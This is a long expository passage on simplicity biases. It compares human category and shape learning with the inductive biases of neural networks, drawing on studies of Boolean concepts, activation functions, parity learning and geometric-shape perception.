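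Their model, Rational Rules, writes every rule as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a list of conditions joined by "and". A random process builds each rule, either adding another condition or stopping at each step, and a rule's prior is the probability that this process produces it. With four features, a rule that mentions one of them has a prior of about 0.0017. The rule "the first and third, or the second and fourth" has a prior of about 0.00000006, roughly 29,000 times smaller. Priors can also differ between rules of the same length, as a rule with four mentions is nearly three times as probable if it uses one feature twice and leaves another out than if it uses each feature once.

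The model then checks each rule against the examples and multiplies the rule's probability by e^(−b) for each example it gets wrong, where b is an adjustable number. If b is 3, one mistake cuts the probability to about a twentieth. To classify a new object, the model combines the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their probabilities. With b at 3, its error rates for the six types are 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, which is the usual human order. The model reproduces this order, while the corrected formula lengths do not, because its predictions also draw on short rules that are only roughly right. Several such rules exist for types III to V, but no short rule does better than chance on type VI.

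To test inference from sparse evidence, the researchers showed 47 students amoebas that varied in seven features, making 128 possible kinds. In each of 140 runs, a student saw three to six members of a category and two non-members, all chosen at random, and then classified all 128 kinds without being told which answers were right. With its settings fixed in advance, the model predicted the students' answers better than coin-tossing in 85% of the runs. In a typical run, it gave the 128 answers roughly a million billion times the probability that coin-tossing would. Most students seemed to be using rules that mentioned only one or two features.

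In one run, a student saw three members and two non-members. The rule "the first feature is on" fitted all five, but 97% of the student's answers followed the rule "the fifth feature is off", which gets one of the five wrong. The two rules are equally long, so a bias towards short rules doesn't explain why the student used the one that fitted worse. The model can predict that such a student will probably use some one-feature rule, but not which one.

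These results depend on which features count as primitive, as well as on which connectives do. Goodman and colleagues discuss two categories whose members vary continuously along two dimensions. In one, the boundary depends on a single dimension. The other is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so its boundary depends on both. People find the first considerably easier. A learner whose primitives were the sum and difference of the two dimensions would find the second easier, so the result is evidence that people's primitives are the original dimensions.

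### Which connectives do people use?

Piantadosi and colleagues tried to discover the language in which people form hypotheses. They taught 108 categories to 1,596 people online, telling them that they were learning "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each person saw 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes in three sizes. For each set, they said which objects were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. Some categories were as easy as "blue", and others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a blue object". People answered correctly 78% of the time, compared with 56% expected from guessing.

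The researchers then built a learner for each candidate language. Every learner favored rules that were short in its own language, gave less weight to older examples and allowed for some noise. Each category had two sequences of examples. The researchers adjusted each learner to fit people's answers to one sequence, then scored it on how well it predicted their answers to the other. They used the second sequence to guard against choosing a language that only fit answers already known.

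For the categories that need only simple logic, some of the results were:

| Learner | Points behind the best | Variation in answers explained | Variation in average difficulty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 0 | 88% | 60% |
| The same without "implies" | 8 | 88% | 64% |
| Alternatives joined by "or", as in Rational Rules | 47 | 89% | 66% |
| "And", "or", "not" | 130 | 87% | 70% |
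| "Not both" as the only connective | 519 | 84% | 61% |
| The best language, but with no preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% | 6% |
| Comparison with remembered examples, without rules | 7,338 | 55% | 15% |

(The points are differences in the natural logarithm of the probability that each learner gave to people's answers.)

The clearest result, near the bottom of the table, is that a learner with the best language but no preference for short rules predicts almost nothing about which categories people find hard. There is also good evidence against "not both" as people's only connective, so their primitives are evidently not the smallest set that would suffice. Logicians can define every other connective from "not both", but even "A or B" then becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", which mentions A and B four times in total instead of two.

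The evidence on exclusive-or is harder to interpret. "If and only if" is exclusive-or with a "not" in front, so a language that has either one can express the other by adding a "not". The two best learners can both express exclusive-or this easily, which seems to contradict what type VI suggests, but the learner that joins alternatives with "or" has neither connective and does nearly as well. When the researchers repeated the analysis, the order of the top four languages changed from run to run. A cautious statistical test also found no reliable difference between the best language and the one with only "and", "or" and "not", which predicts average difficulty better.

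The contradiction with type VI mostly disappears if connectives count toward complexity. Boolean complexity does not count them, whereas the learners here fit a probability to each one, and a less probable primitive takes more bits. Suppose that each exclusive-or adds as much complexity as one and a half feature mentions, and that the other connectives add none. The simplest descriptions of the six types then have complexities of 1, 3.5, 4, 5, 4.5 and 6. That is the usual human order, with type II below type III and parity at the top, and any value between one and two mentions gives the same order. Fitting one number to one ordering is weak evidence. Still, it shows that people's trouble with parity is evidence against an exclusive-or primitive that adds little complexity, but leaves open whether they have one that adds more. Piantadosi and colleagues describe "if and only if" in their best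 language as a low-probability operation that still improves the fit.

For the full set of 108 categories, the best language also included "some object", "every object" and "at most one object". It explained 66% of the variation in answers, against 58% for the best language without them. Adding "there is some colour such that" made the predictions worse in every combination the researchers tried. The psychologist Kemp had already concluded that people generalise over objects more readily than over features. Piantadosi and colleagues stress that people can obviously generalise over features too, but the experiment is about which kinds of generalisation they tend to use when they learn from examples.

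### Difficulty that changes with the material

The usual order of the six types comes from adults looking at features that are easy to tell apart. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) collects cases where the order changes. When the features are hard to separate by eye, such as the brightness, saturation and hue of a colour, the order for adults, from easiest to hardest, is I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Rhesus monkeys and children aged three to eight also find type II harder than the types that usually follow it. Even when the features are easy to tell apart, a 2012 review with new experiments found that type II has an advantage only if the instructions encourage people to look for rules or to attend to particular features.

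The alternative order makes sense for a learner who relies on how much each feature reveals by itself. Under the type IV rule, a taster who calls every hot bowl tasty is right about six bowls out of eight, and she would do equally well using brightness or smell. Type III has two features that predict this well, type V has one, and types II and VI have none. Type II still comes before type VI because two of its features together determine the answer, while any two features in type VI leave it completely uncertain. Pape and colleagues measure how uncertain the answer remains after a learner knows some of the features. Averaging this uncertainty over all choices of features gives the alternative order, while using only the most informative choice gives the usual one.

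So a single list of human primitives won't predict difficulty in every setting. The same person may compare objects as wholes when their features blend together, and apply logical rules when they don't. Similarly, Rosedahl and Ashby think Boolean complexity best predicts difficulty when people can state the best rule in words. When the best strategy can't be put into words, Rosedahl and Ashby instead use a measure of similarity within and between the categories.

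The psychologist Ansgar Endress takes the objection further. Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn. His main argument is that the same operation can be easy in one domain and hard in another:

- Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but they learn to associate a taste with pain only with difficulty, if at all.
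- Seven-month-old babies who have heard syllables in the pattern of "ledidi" recognise the pattern in new syllables. Adults can learn repetition patterns across kinds of thing, such as animals and clothes, but failed to learn them across nouns and verbs, even though they could tell nouns from verbs.

An association is the same computation whichever two things it connects, and a repetition is the same pattern whatever repeats. If formal complexity determined difficulty, each should be equally difficult in every case. Endress also points out that people notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than that it consists of two identical copies side by side, although making the symmetrical figure takes the extra step of reflecting one copy.

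These examples are strong evidence against any measure that ignores the learner, but weaker evidence against one that accounts for the learner's primitives, as Endress himself says a workable measure must. If the visual system has a detector for symmetry, then symmetry is a primitive and its description is short. But we need independent evidence for the primitive, or we could invent a new one to explain every surprising result. One way to get that evidence is to score each language on a second sequence of examples, as Piantadosi and colleagues did. Endress's examples suggest a stricter test, which is to fit the primitives in one domain and test them in another.

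### Counting causes

Outside the laboratory, people choose between explanations more often than between logical formulas, and they may judge explanations by how many causes they involve. Tania Lombrozo tested this in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007). Participants read about an alien patient with two symptoms. A single disease could explain both, or the patient could have two diseases that each explained one. When nothing else distinguished the explanations, participants preferred the single disease.

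Lombrozo then set simplicity against probability by telling people how common the diseases were. Suppose, for example, that the single disease affects one alien in a hundred, and each of the other two independently affects one in five. One alien in 25 will then have both of the other two, which makes the two-disease explanation four times as probable. Her participants took such information into account, but they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they gave up the single cause. Some who kept to a simple but improbable explanation later overestimated how common its disease was. In a final experiment, participants could overcome their preference for one disease when the information unambiguously favoured two.

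She concluded that people give explanations with fewer causes a higher prior probability, and rely on that prior when the evidence about probability is unclear. The experimenter told participants which diseases existed, so everyone counted causes in the same vocabulary. If alien doctors had a single name for having both of the other diseases, the two-disease explanation would also take one word. The experiments don't show whether people would then count it as one cause.

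### Thor and Maxwell's equations

In his 2007 essay *Occam's Razor*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, uses lightning to show that counting words can be a misleading way to judge how simple an explanation is. He compares the explanation that Thor, the Norse god of thunder, is angry with physicists' explanation, which uses Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Anyone can follow the Thor explanation, which takes one short sentence, while the physicists' explanation takes years of study. But a computer program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one that simulates a mind that can take offence and decide to throw a thunderbolt.

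Thor seems simple because the listener's brain supplies most of the description. People's brains are well equipped to understand other people, so from the word "angry" alone they can infer a lot about what someone wants and will do next. They are not similarly equipped to understand electromagnetic fields. A reader commenting on the essay *Occam's Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts* makes the same point about "god did it", where the short word "god" stands for a very complicated concept.

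Yudkowsky's comparison also depends on the choice of machine, since one with a human-like mind built in could run the Thor hypothesis from a very short program. A person is in some ways like that machine. A learner without a human-like mind would have to work out what anger is, and what an angry god might do, before it could use the Thor hypothesis to predict anything.

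## Which functions neural networks find simple

Nobody writes down a description language for a neural network. A network consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. Many functions usually fit those examples, yet networks of the same design tend to end up with similar ones. Much of the explanation comes from the properties of untrained networks.

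### From weights to functions

The perceptron is about the simplest neural network. To classify a bowl of oatmeal, it adds up the weights of the features the bowl has and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Suppose the weights are 4 for hot, −1 for bright and −2 for reeking. Every hot bowl then scores at least 1 and no cold bowl scores above 0, so the perceptron computes the rule "hot". Weights of 5, −1 and −1 compute the same rule, as do infinitely many others. Researchers call the mapping from each setting of the weights to the function it computes the parameter-function map.

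If we draw the weights at random, some functions come up much more often than others. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved a surprisingly neat result about this. Take a perceptron with n on-or-off inputs, and draw its weights from any distribution that treats positive and negative values alike. The number of inputs that get the answer yes is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With the taster's three features, each number of tasty bowls from 0 to 7 has a probability of 1/8. (It can't be 8, because a bowl with none of the features always scores zero.)

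The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs second. Suppose the sizes are 1, 2 and 4. There are eight ways to choose the signs, and each gives a different number of tasty bowls, from zero when all three are negative to seven when all are positive. For example, one bowl is tasty if only the 1 is positive, and two are if only the 2 is positive. Mingard and colleagues show that each choice of signs gives a different number whatever the sizes are. All choices of signs are equally likely, so all the numbers are too.

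But a perceptron can compute only one function with no tasty bowls, and six with four tasty bowls. The single function gets a whole eighth of the probability, while the six have to share one. If we draw each weight evenly from between −1 and 1, we can work out the exact probability of particular rules, and convert it into a code length with the formula L = −log₂ P:

| A bowl is tasty if it is | Probability | Code length in bits | Symbols in the taster's language |
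|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | 1/8 | 3 | 1 |
| hot and not bright and not reeking | 1/24 | 4.6 | 7 |
| hot and not bright | 1/48 | 5.6 | 4 |
| hot | 1/48 | 5.6 | 1 |
| hot or bright, but not both | 0 | none | 9 |

The perceptron's simplicity ordering therefore differs from the taster's. "Hot" takes one symbol in her language, but random weights produce it only half as often as a rule that takes seven symbols. The perceptron is biased towards rules that give almost every bowl the same answer, which Mingard and colleagues call low-entropy rules. The last rule never appears because no setting of the weights can compute exclusive-or.

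### Deeper networks

Larger networks can compute exclusive-or because they arrange many units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The most popular activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Another, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. With enough units, such a network can compute any Boolean function, which is a function that takes on-or-off inputs and returns yes or no.

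*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports which Boolean functions deep neural networks produce. A 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, also described the experiments. The networks had seven inputs, ten layers and tanh units. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded the function that each one computed.

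If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions kept coming back. To see which, the researchers wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers and estimated the string's complexity, K, from how well it compresses. The probability of a function fell off roughly as 2^(−K), so each extra bit of estimated complexity halved it. (More exactly, the probability stays below a bound of the form 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the network but not on the function.)

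This rate of decline matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so there are about a million times as many functions of complexity 60 as of complexity 40. If each of the more complex functions is also a million times less likely, random weights produce the two levels of complexity equally often. But if each is only a thousand times less likely, random weights produce the more complex level a thousand times as often. A network can therefore favour each simple function over each complex one and still produce complex functions nearly all the time.

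The researchers weakened the bias toward simple functions in tanh networks by widening the spread of the initial weights from 1 to 8. When the weights are large, tanh's S-curve acts almost like a sudden step, and small differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. The same change had almost no effect in a ReLU network.

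They then trained both kinds of tanh network on 64 of the 128 input combinations, until the networks got every answer right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than guessing, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. The networks with narrow initial weights made far fewer errors than those with wide initial weights when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The networks with narrow initial weights most often settled on a function simpler than the target, while the others typically settled on a more complex one.

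This is better evidence than a correlation across different designs, because only the spread of the initial weights differed. The spread could also affect how training proceeds, so the researchers checked whether they could predict the results without using training. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850, of getting all 64 random examples right. They multiplied chances like this by the untrained network's prior, and the resulting predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that the trained networks had found. At this scale, training seems to act much like drawing weights at random until they fit the examples.

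This is harder to check on realistic tasks, because nobody can list all the functions of an image. On two standard image sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, wider initial weights and more layers again made tanh networks generalise worse. When Mingard and colleagues replaced a quarter or a half of the digits' labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of networks with narrower initial weights shrank. They present this as a similar pattern and say they couldn't do the full calculation for these networks.

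### What the compression estimate measures

The complexity estimate comes from the Lempel-Ziv method, which reads a string from left to right and builds a dictionary of new chunks. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary. The method detects repetition but can miss other kinds of order. For example, it gives the binary digits of π a high complexity, although a short program can print them.

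Mingard and colleagues use the estimate as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate. They say that other measures give similar results, and they note in their 2019 paper that the estimate correlates with the length of logical formulas on these functions. They also say their networks resemble Solomonoff's method, because both allow every hypothesis and give exponentially more weight to simple ones. In the preprint, they say it will take much more work to find out whether the connection is superficial or profound.

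Sterkenburg thinks the link between a network's prior and a universal prior is superficial. He accepts that the network's prior resembles the one associated with a popular compression method, and that this may turn out to be important. But he doubts that it is useful, "or even meaningful", to call the network's prior a proxy for a universal one. He objects in general to calling a computable method an approximation of Solomonoff's prior, because with a suitable choice of machine, every such method counts as one. He thinks that after identifying the bias, researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

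His objection applies to the interpretation of the experiments, not the measurements. The researchers took their compression method from earlier work rather than designing it to fit these networks, and the networks' probabilities could have turned out to be unrelated to it, so the claim of a simplicity bias is substantive. But this gives no reason to expect another network design to produce the same ordering, or the ordering to agree with every reasonable description language.

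### Smooth functions and insensitive functions

Compressing a list of answers works for seven inputs, but an image has thousands of inputs, each with many possible values, so researchers often measure how smooth a function is instead. We can build almost any curve by adding waves. Slow, low-frequency waves give the curve its broad shape, and faster waves add fine detail.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, score a function by the average frequency of its waves, weighted by their strength. A curve made of a wave of strength 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of strength 1 at frequency 9 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3. If the two waves were equally strong, it would score 5. The researchers gave small networks random weights, computed the output at every point of a two-dimensional grid, and scored the resulting pattern. Virtually every ReLU network produced a smooth, low-frequency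 function, whatever its depth and the size of its weights. (The title refers to the redshift of astronomy, in which light reaches us at a lower frequency than the one at which it left.)

Low frequencies also have an advantage during training. Rahaman and colleagues argued in 2018 that ReLU networks learn them first, a tendency now known as spectral bias. If the target is a gentle slope with a small ripple on it, the network fits the slope early and the ripple late, so stopping the training early gives a smooth function. Something similar seems to happen with language. *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers* found that transformers trained on ordinary text learn interactions among a few words before interactions among more words. Spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns things, whereas the results for random weights concern what it computes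 before training, and a network design can have both biases.

For on-or-off inputs, the counterpart of a high frequency is high sensitivity. To find a rule's average sensitivity, take each possible input, flip its features one at a time, and count how many of the flips change the answer. Then average over all the inputs. For the six types of category that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used, the results are:

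| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of flips, out of three, that change the answer | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Usual human order, easiest first | 1st | 2nd | 3rd to 5th | 3rd to 5th | 3rd to 5th | 6th |

A learner that favours insensitive rules should find types III and IV easier than type II, whereas adults usually find them harder.

Several studies have found such a bias in transformers. Bhattamishra (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared them with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Both were trained on functions that have low sensitivity and depend on only a few inputs. Even when some training labels were wrong, the transformers generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the errors and did poorly on new cases. *Simplicity Bias of Transformers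 to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2024) also describes the bias in terms of sensitivity.

More recently, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) questioned in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* whether sensitivity is the right measure. They point out that it doesn't extend naturally to inputs that vary continuously, and that it doesn't explain why the output of large language models depends mostly on a few of the input's tokens (words and word fragments). A majority vote among 101 inputs illustrates the second problem, because its average sensitivity is about 8, the same as that of parity on only eight inputs. Haris and colleagues propose measuring how well the output withstands noise in the input, instead of a change to a single token.

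### Parity

Parity, the odd-number rule of type VI, shows how these measures differ from description length. It takes only a few symbols to write in a language with exclusive-or, but it is as sensitive as a function can be, because flipping any single input always changes its answer.

Networks can easily represent it. If s is the number of features that a bowl has, a layer of three ReLU units can compute

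s − 2 × max(0, s − 1) + 2 × max(0, s − 2),

which zigzags through 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. With 40 inputs, the same construction needs 40 units, which is tiny by modern standards. The difficulty is in finding the right weights.

Networks normally find their weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. Suppose the target is the parity of some unknown subset of 20 inputs. As with type VI, someone who knows all but one of the relevant inputs can still only guess the answer. So a network that has learned part of the rule does no better than one that has learned none of it, and gradient descent can't use the error to find which way to adjust the weights.

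We can estimate how faint the hint is. The nudge to a weight depends on the correlation, across the examples, between the right answer and the effect of changing that weight. There are 2²⁰ subsets of 20 inputs, or about a million, and each has its own parity function. These functions are uncorrelated with one another, so if we scale any fixed effect to have an average square of 1, the squares of its correlations with them add up to at most 1. The average square is then at most about one in a million, which corresponds to a correlation of about one in a thousand. Random variation in a sample of m examples is about 1/√m, so the network needs around a million examples before the correct nudge stands out. With 40 inputs, it needs about a trillion.

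This argument also suggests when networks can learn parity. If we know that only three of the 40 inputs matter, there are 9,880 possible subsets instead of a trillion, and about ten thousand examples may be enough. Giving the network the running parity after each input also helps, because each step is then an exclusive-or of two bits. So does choosing a design or starting weights that already suit the target.

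*Neural Redshift* tested that last option on a close relative of parity. The inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the right answer depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by M. Parity has the same form, with M equal to 2. The researchers used M = 10, 7 and 4. A smaller M means a higher frequency, because the answer switches more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task only for M = 10. For M = 7 and 4, they could get every training example right but failed on new ones, so they had found some other function that fitted the training examples.

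Teney and colleagues then replaced ReLU with tanh, sine or a bell-shaped activation function, and multiplied each unit's input by a constant to adjust the network's bias. With the right constant, some of these networks learned all three versions, and the best constant was larger for the higher frequencies. Some activation functions failed whatever the constant was, so a network can match the target's overall complexity and still fail to learn it.

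Sine has an obvious advantage here because a single sine unit can tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, however many inputs there are. If every input has a weight of π and the unit's constant is −π/2, the unit outputs 1 when the number is odd and −1 when it is even. A sine unit makes repetition easy to express, just as adding "crisp" to the taster's vocabulary made one combination of features easy to express. Finding a hidden subset is still difficult, though, because the calculation above doesn't depend on the activation function.

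### How design changes the ordering

Before *Neural Redshift*, many researchers thought that a simplicity bias came from gradient descent or belonged to neural networks in general. By 2024 there was already evidence against the first view. Chiang and colleagues had found that networks trained without gradients could generalise well about as often as networks trained with them. *Neural Redshift* also provided evidence against the second, by changing one component at a time in networks with random weights:

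| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of the functions it computes |
|---|---|
| More units in each layer | none |
| More layers, or larger weights | higher with tanh, sine and bell-shaped units; almost no change with ReLU |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size | removes the effect of larger weights |
| Residual connections, which let signals skip past a layer | very low for every activation function |
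| Units that multiply signals together | higher, even with ReLU |

The researchers also built a network with no preference for any frequency. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could fit the network to training data, but the network was practically useless for predicting new data.

In another experiment, they trained networks on images that each showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour. The target number was proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity, so a network could fit the data using either. In the test images, only one of the two was informative. Networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. Raising the multiplier on tanh, sine or bell-shaped units made networks better at using the digit up to a point, then worse. The training images were the same throughout, so the network's design determined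 which rule it learned.

The same components matter in transformers. Teney and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the language model GPT-2 with random ones and generated a sequence of 100 tokens from each of 1,000 random settings. The sequences were much more repetitive than random text. Switching the activation function to ReLU made them simpler, while switching it to tanh or sine made them more complex.

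A year later, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, asked which bias would be best for a given task. They had a computer design the activation function, starting from a flat line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with this function, and an outer loop moved the points to improve the network's accuracy on examples held back from training. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would work for any network of that kind.

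For classifying images, the learned functions brought almost no improvement. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve very like GELU, an activation function already in wide use. Researchers had apparently found a nearly ideal design for this task by trial and error. Other tasks gave different results:

- **Predicting a number.** When the network had to output a digit's value instead of choosing among ten labels, ReLU did worse. The learned functions were more irregular and helped the network to compute more complex functions, and the more complex functions were more accurate.
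- **Tables of data.** On 16 sets of tabular data, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. Learned activation functions closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as Saturday instead of Friday, can make a large difference to the right answer, and smooth functions handle this badly.
- **Remainders.** When adding numbers and taking the remainder, ReLU networks either never generalised or did so only long after they had fitted the training examples, a delay called grokking. The learned function looked like a sine wave, and on one version of the task the network generalised about ten times faster.

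The researchers also learned a single activation function for 22 arithmetic tasks of this kind. Average accuracy rose from 19.9% with ReLU to 61.5%.

Their last test again gave networks two rules that fitted equally well. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either one was enough to identify the right label. ReLU networks used only the digit, and their accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing when the researchers made the digit uninformative. One learned activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, and another made it rely more on the digit. But after long training, the network with the first function relied mainly on the digit too. Changing the activation function can therefore change which rule a network learns first without changing which one it ends up using.

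These results show that neural networks do not all share one simplicity ordering, although the designs that people mostly use may still share one. Teney and colleagues say that the usual bias works well on average. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a frequency-based measure to examine which kinds of image classification task the bias helps with. A single complexity score also leaves a lot out. On one set of images, Teney and colleagues found networks with the same measured complexity but different accuracy, so their activation functions must have favoured different functions of equal complexity.

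### Attention and the starting point

Recent work examines attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier item in the input contributes to the current output. Attention scores each item by comparing a query with the item's key, then combines the items' values according to those scores. Linear attention multiplies each value by its score and takes the average. Softmax attention, the standard kind, first raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, then uses these numbers to weight the values.

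Suppose two items have scores of 1 and 0. Softmax gives them 73% and 27% of the weight. If we multiply both scores by five, the first item gets more than 99%, so softmax nearly picks out a single item. With linear attention, the same change would only make the output five times as large.

Pari, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Bias in Attention*, found that linear attention did better at regression, where the model has to work out a numerical relationship from examples in its input, while softmax attention did better at looking up a particular item. They then replaced the fixed formula with a polynomial in the attention scores, whose coefficients the network learns. These polynomials include linear attention exactly and can approximate softmax, since e^s can be approximated by 1 + s + s²/2 + ….

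When the polynomial started as linear attention, the model performed almost as well as the better of the two fixed kinds of attention on both tasks. On regression, it did better than when the polynomial started as an approximation of softmax. Both versions could express the same functions, so the difference must come from where training began.

This is compatible with *Neural Redshift*, because the two experiments changed different things. *Neural Redshift* kept the activation function fixed and changed only the starting weights. Starting from weights that computed a complex function did not lead to a complex result if the network's design favoured simple ones. In Pari and colleagues' experiment, the coefficients determine the shape of the attention function itself, so changing their starting values gave the network a different design for the early part of its training.

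## People and networks compared on shapes and noisy patterns

Psychologists and neural network researchers measure simplicity so differently that their results are hard to compare. Several groups have avoided this problem by giving people and networks the same pictures.

### Finding the odd quadrilateral

In 2021 the cognitive scientists Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published an odd-one-out test with four-sided shapes. Each display contained six shapes. Five were identical apart from small changes in size and rotation, and the participant had to find the sixth.

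*Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision* (Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 11 basic shapes, which ranged from a square to a quadrilateral with no parallel sides, right angles, equal sides or equal angles. All had the same average distance between corners. The researchers made each odd one out by moving the bottom right corner a fixed distance, so an odd square differed from the other squares by as much as an odd irregular shape differed from the other irregular shapes.

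Sablé-Meyer, Benjamin and colleagues (2026) report in *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* that people were wrong less than 5% of the time with shapes like squares and rectangles, and more than 40% of the time with irregular ones. Someone who guessed would be wrong 83% of the time. Preschoolers and Himba adults in Namibia who had no formal Western schooling showed the same effect. If people only compared the positions of the corners, all 11 shapes should have been about equally hard.

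The researchers also trained baboons on the task, and regularity did not affect their performance. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, predicted the baboons' results well but could not account for the human results.

Adriano and colleagues later ran a touch version of the test with nine adults who had been blind from birth and 13 blindfolded sighted adults. Participants had 25 seconds to feel six raised outlines on a card. Both groups made more errors as the shapes became less regular, and the effect was stronger in the blind group. The result shows that the effect doesn't depend on having seen squares, though the groups were small and blind people have still handled boxes and tables all their lives.

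### The proposed language of geometry

To explain the difference between people and baboons, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues proposed that people process shapes in two stages. The first, which other primates share, recognises images much as a convolutional network does. In the second, which the researchers think only people have, the mind encodes the shape in an internal description language of geometric primitives.

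In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) set out two versions of this idea. The version for quadrilaterals lists 22 possible properties: four for right angles, and six each for pairs of equal angles, pairs of equal sides and pairs of parallel sides. A square has 18 of these properties, a rectangle 14, a rhombus 10, an ordinary parallelogram six and a completely irregular shape none. The difference between two shapes is the number of properties that only one of them has, so a square differs from a rectangle by four and from the irregular shape by 18.

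The other version is a small programming language for drawing. Some of its primitives move, turn or trace with a pen, and others join instructions, repeat them or reuse a piece of program. The description length of a shape is the number of primitives in the shortest program that draws it. A square has a short program because it repeats the same two instructions, "trace a side" and "turn through a right angle", four times. An irregular quadrilateral needs different instructions for each side and corner.

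Sablé-Meyer and others tested this language in 2022 with 68 shapes. They asked 125 adults to study a shape for as long as they liked, wait two seconds, and then pick it out from six. People took longer to study and to pick out shapes with longer programs.

These lengths depend on the language's primitives, just as the lengths of category descriptions depend on the logical connectives available. Without "repeat" or some other way to reuse instructions, a program for a square would have to list all four sides and the turns between them, like a program for any other quadrilateral, and would lose most of its advantage in length. So the results are evidence that people's language for shapes has some way to express repetition concisely.

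### What larger networks changed

The 2021 study suggested that networks see shapes as baboons do, and that only an explicitly geometric language could explain how people see them. In 2024 Campbell and colleagues reported that much larger networks behaved more like people. Pajot and colleagues followed this up with a wide range of networks, which had 20 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 2 billion images.

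Their first test used the same 11 quadrilaterals. In data from an earlier experiment, 330 people had looked for one shape among eight copies of another. The researchers measured how different two shapes seemed by dividing the success rate by the average response time. For example, if people found a shape 90% of the time and took three seconds on average, the score would be 0.3.

The researchers measured similarity in a network by the distances between its internal representations of the pictures. Each layer turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and two pictures are similar for that layer if their lists are close. The researchers showed every network 36 versions of each shape, at different sizes and angles, and averaged the distances for each of the 55 pairs of shapes. They correlated these averages with the human scores.

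The best networks reached a correlation of about 0.9, while the checklist of properties reached 0.68. No model could be expected to exceed 0.99, which is how well one half of the participants predicted the other half. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues had found that the checklist carried 3.6 times as much weight as an older convolutional network when they combined the two. When Pajot and colleagues added DINOv3, a recent network that learns from images without labels, the checklist no longer improved the predictions.

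The comparison slightly favoured the networks. For each network, the researchers used the layer that matched people best, although in almost half of the networks this was the last layer. The checklist had no adjustable parameters, and it gave a right angle the same weight as a pair of equal sides. Pajot and colleagues considered fitting the weights but decided that 11 shapes were too few to do it reliably. Even so, the claim that networks can't reproduce the human pattern for quadrilaterals no longer holds.

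The networks did less well on the 68 shapes from the memory experiment. Here the researchers predicted how long people took to pick out the shape they had studied. They assumed that a choice is harder when the wrong answers resemble the right one, so they measured difficulty by adding up 1/distance for the five wrong answers, where distance is how far each is from the right one. A wrong answer at a distance of 2 adds 0.5, and one at a distance of 10 adds only 0.1. The researchers also removed the effect of brightness, since shapes with more lines make darker pictures.

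The best network's difficulty scores had a correlation of 0.54 with people's choice times, which explained about 29% of the variation. When the researchers added the length of each shape's drawing program, the correlation rose to 0.71, or about 50% of the variation. The ceiling was 0.90, or 81%.

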